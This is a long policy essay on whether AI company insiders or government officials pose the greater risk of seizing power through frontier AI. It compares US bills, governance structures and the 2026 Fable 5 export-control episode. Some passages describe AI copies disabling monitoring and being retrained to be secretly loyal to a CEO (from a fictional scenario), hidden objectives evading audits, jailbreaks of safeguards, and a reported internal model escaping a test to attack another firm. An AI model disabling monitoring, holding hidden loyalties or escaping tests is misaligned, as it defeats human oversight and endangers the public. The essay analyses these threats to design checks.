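AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional scenario in which a founder could seize power in secret. The chief executive has access to an internal model that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. He tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he lacks. Copies of the model then disable the monitoring and retrain the firm's other AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, so no engineer has to agree to a coup or even know about it.

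His motive resembles a president's. He expects the government to nationalise the firm, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI, and he sees that he is losing his chance to stay in control. He acts just before an oversight committee arrives. If real founders reasoned like this, a government that talked about controls for a year before imposing any could give them both a reason to act and the time to do it. The story is invented and proves nothing about how executives would behave, but politicians don't seem to be the only people who fear being pushed aside.

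Presidents and executives have different opportunities to seize power. A president has soldiers who are used to obeying him and emergency laws that can give cover to illegal orders. An executive could keep the early steps secret, but would at some point have to turn control of software into control of a country. In the story, the government does this for the executive by shutting down the firm's rivals and spreading its AI through the economy and the armed forces.

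### What the published guesses mean

The AI Futures Project's team members give estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself. If the chance of an AI takeover were 25%, for example, the unconditional range would be 1.5% to 15%. These estimates cover one person acting alone, and the team thinks the probability is higher if small groups are included.

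The story also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. It further assumes that a single company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power and takes his chance. The team explicitly leaves readers to decide how dubious the last assumption is, which leaves most of the question of motive open.

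Tom Davidson, a co-author of the coup report, estimates roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, against perhaps 2% without AI, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He does not think anyone at a leading AI company is planning one today.

These figures measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other or conclude from them that chief executives are as dangerous as everyone combined. Davidson's estimate has a time limit and includes coups by heads of state, while the other has no stated time limit and concerns an outcome much more extreme than most coups. Insider capture, as defined here, also includes lesser abuses, such as a founder quietly steering a few ministries, so *p* could be higher than the chance of a dictatorship.

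All of these numbers are judgements rather than results derived from a dataset, and the people who publish them are mostly those who already found the danger worth studying. The estimates are still useful for showing how much informed people disagree. Thoughtful people who have spent years on the subject differ by a factor of ten about chief executives alone, so anyone who claims to know *p* precisely should probably be ignored.

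### Do past rates still apply?

Every case in the datasets dates from a time when seizing power took many human helpers. The choice of reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable, therefore matters a great deal. It is unclear whether a future president with an AI-run army should be compared with past presidents, or an AI founder with past businessmen.

For presidents, the historical rates are probably least reliable where they are lowest, in rich, old democracies. Treisman explains the stability of rich democracies partly by their educated, well-connected populations, which are better able to watch their leaders and resist them. Their resistance would be less effective if the government could replace them with AI. Poorer and younger democracies have less of this protection to lose. AI might therefore make rich, old democracies more like the others, in which case the right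 estimate for the United States would rise from Treisman's figures toward the average.

AI would probably affect elected leaders mainly by changing how many of them find an attempt worth making. It can't raise the success rate of those who already try by as much, because that rate is above 80%.

For founders, the adjustment could be far larger, but there is nothing to base it on because they have essentially no record of seizing power in rich democracies. If that is only because they lacked helpers, AI would remove that obstacle, and past data would provide no guidance about the new rate. It would then be wrong to multiply the old rate by five, which is roughly how much AI raises the general risk in Davidson's estimate, and conclude that the risk from founders is still close to zero.

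Davidson expects a sharp change once AI can fully replace people in the army and the government. As long as it merely assists them, a leader still has to persuade them. Until then, the historical record seems a fairly good guide, and it favours the view that elected leaders are likelier than founders to try to take power illegitimately. Elected leaders have tried repeatedly and already have the means, while a wealthy founder who tried now would still have to find an army. After that change, the ranking becomes much less certain, and it could reverse if one firm is far ahead and the government has not noticed.

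Group averages may also be the wrong way to answer this question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has proposed leaving AI development to companies with shareholders around the world, doubted that the academic literature comparing corruption in the public and private sectors would offer much useful signal. The answer might instead depend on how much one trusts the specific people likely to lead the AI companies, compared with those likely to run or control a government project in the next few years.

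This reply is sensible for a short-term decision. There are only a handful of relevant chief executives, and much is known about how each has treated colleagues, boards and promises. The same is true of a president in office and the people around him. In such a small group, one unusually ruthless or scrupulous person could easily outweigh any difference in the base rates.

Judging the particular people involved works less well for legislation. A mandated check may last for thirty years, and a founder could plausibly stay in charge for most of that time while the presidency changes hands several times. Legislators can form a view of the founder now, but they have little to go on except the base rate for a future president who is still at university.

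## What can government checks do against company insiders?

A founder who wants to misuse a firm's AI first has to get past the directors, investors and staff who could stop him. Weaker private safeguards raise *p* in the break-even test and leave more misuse for a mandated check to prevent.

### Private safeguards in late 2026

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. But at two large AI developers, Meta and Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), the founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each, according to the companies' annual filings for 2024. This gives them a majority of the votes, so unhappy investors can sell their shares but can't outvote them. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, though he owns only about an eighth of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at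 Alphabet.

Anthropic instead relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They choose a share of the board that was designed to grow into a majority. In 2023, Anthropic disclosed a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but it also lets investors override the trustees. The trustees only choose directors, so they probably wouldn't learn of a secret project inside the firm unless somebody told them.

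The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, although it owned only about a quarter of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider the company's mission and ignore investors' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the reorganisation, and they obtained undertakings before letting it proceed. On paper, this is probably the strongest arrangement in the industry, and it has some backing from public authorities. But when it began, almost the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

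### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already tried once to use its main power, which was to fire the CEO. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear legal authority to do so, and Altman had no special voting rights to block the decision.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday the company agreed to reinstate him. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

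Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. The firm concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concern about product safety had not driven the decision. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

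There is no sign that Altman was attempting anything like insider capture, so the episode is evidence only about whether a board with full legal authority can remove a chief executive whom staff and investors support. This board could not. Employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a high valuation. Many may also have sincerely believed that the board had blundered, because it explained itself very badly. But directors who uncovered a real plot could easily face the same difficulty, because their evidence might be confidential and staff might hear the founder's side first.

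A public order would be harder to evade. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose sponsor has since revised its July text, would let the Commerce secretary restrict a dangerous model. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Staff could still resign and join a rival, but they couldn't escape the order by taking the model with them.

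### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the second episode, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

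The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

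Outsiders can't tell who is right. Firms need to punish careless handling of secrets, since a stolen model could also help someone seize power. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. An executive with something to hide could use the same procedure. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it, but it doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR.

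### Boards were not built to contain political power

These weaknesses are partly by design. Company law exists mainly to stop managers from stealing or wasting investors' money, so directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The citizens of a country whose ministries use the firm's AI have no vote in the company and usually no right to sue. If a founder's hidden influence over those ministries raised profits, it might even benefit shareholders.

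Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce that balance. Constitutions check presidents through courts and legislatures that can compel evidence and whose members don't depend on the president for their jobs. A board has little comparable power over a founder who controls its election or the systems that hold the evidence.

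In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, a coalition that includes the advocacy group ARI (2026) argued that voluntary transparency measures will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", so Congress should require binding government standards and independent audits. The coalition was thinking mostly of models that escape human control. Its argument applies more strongly to insider capture, because the person who decides what the company discloses may be the one with something to hide.

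Competition may also restrain insiders. If several firms have similar models, a founder who tries to dominate a government will face rivals who can expose him, supply the army with other systems and hire his engineers. The threat of losing staff was strong enough at OpenAI in 2023 that the board's decision to fire Sam Altman was reversed within five days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Competition also has an advantage over government checks, because it gives officials no new power over any firm.

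But the employees in that case used their freedom to help the chief executive. Competition also works best on qualities customers can see. A ministry will notice if its AI adviser is slow or expensive, but may never notice that it favours the founder. Rivalry may also encourage firms to replace engineers with AI faster than is prudent. Above all, competition stops working as a check if one firm gets far ahead. It is a good reason to keep *p* low while the race is close, but other safeguards still need to be ready.

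### Which check stops which route

No single check covers all three of the insiders' routes to power: an openly loyal AI workforce, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

**Disclosure** helps mostly against exclusive access. Under the July text, large developers would normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, which would make it harder to keep a lead hidden. A separate bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, to track how much AI research is now done by AI systems. Firms would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four reporting triggers require no actual harm.

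One trigger for disclosure is unauthorised modification of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This would cover two engineers who planted a loyalty in the model without management's knowledge, but it might not cover a chief executive, who could call the change authorised and whose company would write the report. For disclosure alone, the 10% value of *e* in the earlier table seems about right.

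**Outside audits** are the main defence against secret loyalties, but how well they work depends heavily on what auditors can access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. The July text would give auditors unredacted records and access to systems and staff.

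In that experiment, however, researchers had planted the loyalty for others to find. A determined executive with better AI than the auditors would be a much harder opponent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. A regulator who doesn't understand this could accept an impressive report that rules out very little.

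The July text also has a gap here. Its strictest audits apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion over three years, and its lighter yearly audit applies only to those with revenue above $50 million. A firm that sold nothing and kept its model to itself would escape both, although it would be a clear case of exclusive access.

**Inspectors inside the firm** could detect the openly loyal workforce, which an auditor who visits twice a year might miss. They could ask who may use an unrestricted model, whether it keeps logs and who can delete them. Asking this could have stopped the chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story at his first step. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he has heard.

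Regulators in other industries already station inspectors inside the firms they oversee. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, and the New York Federal Reserve has kept examiners inside large banks. One of those examiners, Carmen Segarra, said that her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Even if her account is wrong, inspectors who know less than the people they inspect will tend to rely on those people's explanations, and after a year in the same building they may stop asking for them.

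**Release approval** can keep a secretly loyal model from spreading into ministries and armies, but it does nothing about a model that never leaves the firm. It also depends completely on the tests behind it. A mistaken approval could be worse than none, because a ministry would reasonably treat it as proof that the model was safe.

**Protected whistleblowing** is the only check that does not require an expert regulator, at least at the start, because the employee brings the expertise. It could expose any of the three routes, as long as the plotters need human help. The July text lets anyone report an incident confidentially, but it does not ban dismissing an employee who does. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protection among the provisions of the earlier June draft.

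Whistleblowing becomes less useful as AI takes over the engineers' work, since a founder whose AI systems do everything has no employees who could report him. The *SAFE AI Act*, a bipartisan House draft, would let CAISI require firms to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bill's sponsors are concerned with runaway AI research, but the rule would also keep people involved who could refuse an order or report it.

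Inspectors and protected staff are more effective together, because an employee can tell an inspector where to look. Combined with proper audits, they could plausibly prevent half of insider capture, the figure assumed in the invented starting case. A regulator without good engineers would achieve much less. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. This would also give legislators a second opinion when a minister tells them a model is dangerous.

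### Who could block a model under the US proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills and Anthropic had circulated its own draft, but none had become law. The White House had separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The table compares the power to block in each proposal, using the July text of the *FRONTIER Act*.

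| Proposal | Who may block what | What they must show | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FRONTIER Act* | Commerce secretary may suspend development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgement is enough at first | Washington, DC federal court, normally only after a final order |
| *MONITOR Act* | Regulator may refuse approval for release | Firm needs approval before it releases the model | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the law limits it |
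| *SAFE AI Act* draft | Commerce secretary may block release, and may halt a model in an emergency | Unacceptable danger; for emergencies, serious and immediate danger | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the law limits it |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court may block a model if Commerce asks | Detailed case that the model poses a catastrophic risk | Court itself decides, without deferring to Commerce |

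The *FRONTIER Act* has the most detailed procedure. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger seemed too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The firm could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But courts could intervene during the provisional period only on constitutional grounds, and afterwards a judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

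The procedure's speed is useful against a founder who is moving fast, but the procedure is also where a dishonest secretary would have the most freedom. The bill tries to limit abuse by making it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule covers only actions that rest substantially on that risk, so an official could try to avoid it by citing something else, such as the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026.

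Anthropic's draft bill would give officials much less power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises it because the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would cause the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Auditors could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

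Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself from a capricious executive. That is probably true, but it does not make the company's fear unreasonable. The requirement to persuade a judge first is a serious protection against official capture, and courts can act within days when necessary. The self-certified auditors are harder to defend because they would weaken the check on insiders without doing much to restrain officials. Other measures, such as a licensing board that no minister controls, could keep officials at a distance.

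The *MONITOR Act*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December, would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing. A founder who used his best model only inside the firm would not need that approval. The *SAFE AI Act* draft goes further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong oversight with due process. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a founder who anticipated them would have that long to act.

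A fourth bill would give the Homeland Security Department emergency powers to order companies to act against AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would add little protection against insiders, and it would give these powers to a department that already commands several police forces.

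### A danger the definitions leave out

Even a fast and expert regulator needs legal grounds to act. The July text limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make certain weapons, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

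A founder might quietly steer several ministries without injuring anyone or destroying anything. If he used a model to attack his opponents' computers while closely supervising it, the attack could fall outside the bill's clause on missing human oversight. A model secretly loyal to him might count as evading its developer's control, but only if "developer" means the company rather than the founder, and the threshold of deaths or damage would still apply. The Commerce secretary could therefore discover insider capture under way and have no power under the bill to stop it.

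Ownership disclosure has a similar weakness. Private developers would have to name anyone with a stake of 5% or more, but listed companies would only have to name those with 50% or more. Unless regulators count votes as an "interest", a listed company would not have to name a founder with an eighth of the shares and most of the votes.

Congress could let the regulator suspend internal use of a model when the firm has disabled its logs, refused an auditor access to the training data, or given one executive a version without the usual restrictions. An inspector can establish each of these facts without judging anyone's political intentions, and a falsely accused firm can produce the logs in court. These narrow grounds would be safer than adding "seizure of power" to the list of catastrophic risks, because a hostile administration could then make that accusation against any firm whose executives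 criticised it.

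## What did the US government do with its powers over frontier models in 2026?

In 2026 the federal government restricted frontier models without waiting for new legislation, mostly by using powers that Congress had written for other purposes and in one case by request. These events are the main real-world test so far of whether oversight of an AI firm turns into control over it, but they cover one government over a few months, and officials have kept much of the evidence secret.

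### The Pentagon's supply chain label

The first clash was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, over the company's contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. During the dispute, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) dates this to February, while the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* dates it to March and notes that the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the label in practice stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

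The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that a military customer can object to a supplier's categorical veto over lawful national security work. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The label therefore looks more like punishment than a way to obtain a working model.

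Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and a federal judge concluded that it was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, the Brennan Center reports. The litigation was still going on in July. Although it was slow, this was the most open of the year's disputes, because the public knew what the two sides disagreed about and a judge could rule on it.

### The executive order of 2 June

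In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Partly in response, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review period because he feared it would stifle innovation.

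The order set up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The government would therefore normally be the first outside user of these models.

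Trump cited his general authority as president but no statute, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue if the 30 days became 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, but in practice that option lasted only ten days.

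### The export-control letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

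The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Commerce relied on a rule that fitted the case badly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

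It is also doubtful that answering a prompt is an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only a reply, not the model's weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could respond that foreign firms can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on huge numbers of its answers. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exempt compiled software even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct its source code.

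Rozenshtein is more sympathetic. The rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work to justify a ban on all foreign use.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had to approve it, although ordinary licence applications go to State, Defence and Energy for review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such evaluations. The government published no evaluation. The letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it four days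 later.

Review was weak too. The export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech filed such a lawsuit on 23 June. Four House members, two from each party, couldn't suspend the order themselves but had already asked Commerce what standard it had applied, whether rival models had the same capability and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

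Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials expanded early access to important new models, assign technical staff to work with them and provide significant computing power for government testing and research.

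### How good was the security case?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

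Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than one hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable was not uniquely dangerous. Anthropic seems to have had the stronger argument about the Amazon report itself, although much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

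The wider case for caution was much stronger. Anthropic says that perfect protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company considered the model behind Fable's filters too dangerous for general release. Leicht worries about the concentration of power, but in *Locked Down* he still thinks officials raise fair questions. He finds the firms' answers unsatisfying because they amount to saying that theft or misuse is unlikely for now. He notes that one of OpenAI's internal models later broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

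A short emergency suspension was defensible even on thin evidence, because an official who had just heard that the filters might have failed could not wait months for a study. A false warning would mean customers lost a product for a while, whereas attackers could do irreversible damage if the warning was right. Leaving the suspension in place for two and a half weeks without a public finding is harder to defend, particularly when other available models could do the same things.

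Some people also suspected that the order was part of a vendetta. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other firms. Allies of the administration denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. The government had approved each by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and that it did not think this sort of process should become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

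No official publicly cited a legal power or gave detailed reasons. The decision reportedly came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI had no formal government decision to appeal because, officially, it had made the choice itself.

This weakens the vendetta theory, since OpenAI was working with the Pentagon and still had to wait. It also shows how far the threat of export controls reached. When asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler said firms now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress agree that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice.

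### The framework nobody could read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time but did not publish it. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in September. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had already read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

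The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. These included a seven-page document dated 31 July, *Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*, which officials withheld under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal communications. Protect Democracy had also asked which law authorised the framework and who the trusted partners were. A judge can review these refusals, but three months after the request the government had released no records.

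It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers who had seen them could train their models to pass. But that doesn't justify secrecy about the deadlines, how partners are chosen or how to contest a decision. The seven-page framework may not cover these things, in which case officials would have more freedom than its existence suggests.

### Wright's argument about withheld models

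In his newsletter Nonzero, the writer Robert Wright argues that the most dangerous part of this arrangement is that a president can keep the strongest AI off the market while his own agencies use it. This gives him an advantage over everyone who might check him. A government could run persuasive social media accounts that weaker detection software would miss, or search public records about its opponents for patterns that only the withheld model could find. The advantage grows as models improve. Davidson and colleagues would call this exclusive access, here obtained through a legal order instead of a secret project.

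The government wanted to use the models itself. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff. According to reports that month, the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Spying on a foreign rival is normal work for the NSA, and Wright stresses that there is no evidence that Trump used Mythos to gain power illicitly at home.

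The June order was probably a weak example of the danger. Anthropic says it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, so any advantage the government kept may have come from the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover and which some private organisations also had. Wright's argument is stronger for a future model that is far ahead of its rivals.

An order that blocks a release normally leaves the model with the firm, whose executives can keep using it while competitors and customers cannot. The safest suspension would therefore also restrict how officials and executives use the model while the order is in force.

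Officials could similarly abuse the choice of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this happened, but if the list of partners stayed secret, the excluded party might not find out until after the vote.

Even so, Wright argued in the Washington Post that suspending Fable might have been the right decision. He worried mainly that criminals or terrorists could get past its safeguards and use it to design a virus more contagious and lethal than Covid. Jailbreakers have often beaten such safeguards, and one well-known hacker had already reported some progress against Fable's. Wright likes the idea of licensing frontier models but wants Congress to limit the licensing power and perhaps help exercise it.

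These views are consistent, because a power can be dangerous even if its first use is justified. A justified first use may make the power more dangerous, since firms and the public get used to it before anyone sets limits.

### Leverage and procedure

| Step | Legal power | Who decided | Public reasons | Possible review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain label | Procurement law | Defence secretary | Dispute over contract limits was public | Courts; one judge ruled against the government |
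| Order of 2 June | President's general authority | President; NSA director picks covered models | General concern about cyber risks | No new right to sue |
| Letter of 12 June | Export control law | Commerce secretary | No published finding; officials and allies gave accounts | Narrow court challenge; questions from Congress |
| GPT-5.6 limits | None cited | Reportedly two White House offices | No detailed reasons | No formal order to appeal |
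| Review framework | June order | Several agencies | Text withheld | Lawsuit for the records |

The government had the most leverage when it followed the weakest procedure. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court for months over a label that mainly threatened its government business, but it obeyed an export order with a weaker legal basis within hours. Fable had been released three days earlier and had hundreds of millions of users, so a slow victory in court would have been worth much less than a quick settlement. OpenAI held back its model without being ordered to.

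Besides a delay, officials also got promises of early access, staff and computing power through their power to refuse a licence. This is how a veto can start to work like command power. The promises that have become public all concern testing and security, not elections, critics or political content, and there is no evidence that anyone used a model to keep a leader in office. The events of 2026 therefore don't amount to official capture as defined here. Secrecy makes this less reassuring, because the public has not seen all the terms and officials could have made a political demand in the same private talks.

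The year's events give mixed evidence about *c* in the break-even test. Officials gained a hold on two leading firms without any frontier AI law, which supports a low *c*. But Commerce also switched off a chatbot using rules best known in AI for controlling chip sales, which suggests that loose wording in a new law would raise *c*.

### Would a statute have widened or narrowed the discretion?

A statute's effect would depend on whether it replaced the existing powers or added to them. The Atlantic Council recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period, a right of appeal and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

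The expiry date would have changed nothing in June, because the government withdrew its order after 18 days. The written finding would have mattered far more, because Commerce would have had to explain why Fable was dangerous when weaker models could reproduce the Amazon results. Anthropic could then have contested that explanation before agreeing to anything. Commerce might still have won, and a court might have deferred to it for the first few days.

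War on the Rocks argues that a credible evaluator and the power to act on its findings are separate, and that Congress should provide both. In June, CAISI had the technical expertise but no authority to restrict a model, while the export bureau had some authority but evaluating models was not its main job.

A statute granting clear, limited authority would probably have left officials with less practical discretion than they had in June. A reasonable argument against legislating is that it would remove the legal doubt about whether the government has this authority at all, which gives companies something to bargain with. But that doubt restrained nobody in June, since Anthropic complied anyway and OpenAI never received an order to challenge.

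Leicht warns that laws passed late or in reaction to a crisis have often given the executive more power. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After a serious AI-assisted attack, few legislators would want to be seen insisting on a notice period.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, could have widened the discretion. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. If it had been law in June, Commerce would have had a better answer to the main legal objection to its letter, and it could probably still have sent the letter privately and without a published finding. A law meant to narrow the discretion would have to prevent that. It would also have to cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI, for instance by requiring officials to put them in writing and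 report them to Congress.

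## What becomes of government checks when democracy erodes?

Whatever limits Congress writes into a frontier AI law, officials whom today's legislators have never met will eventually apply it. The fear about inheritance has four steps:

1. A legislature creates a power for a good reason and expects officials like the current ones to use it.
2. A later leader replaces those officials, by waiting for their terms to end or by abolishing their office and setting up a new one.
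3. Courts and media weaken, so fewer people can stop a bad decision or even hear about it.
4. The new officials use the power against the leader's rivals and spare his friends, without changing a word of the statute.

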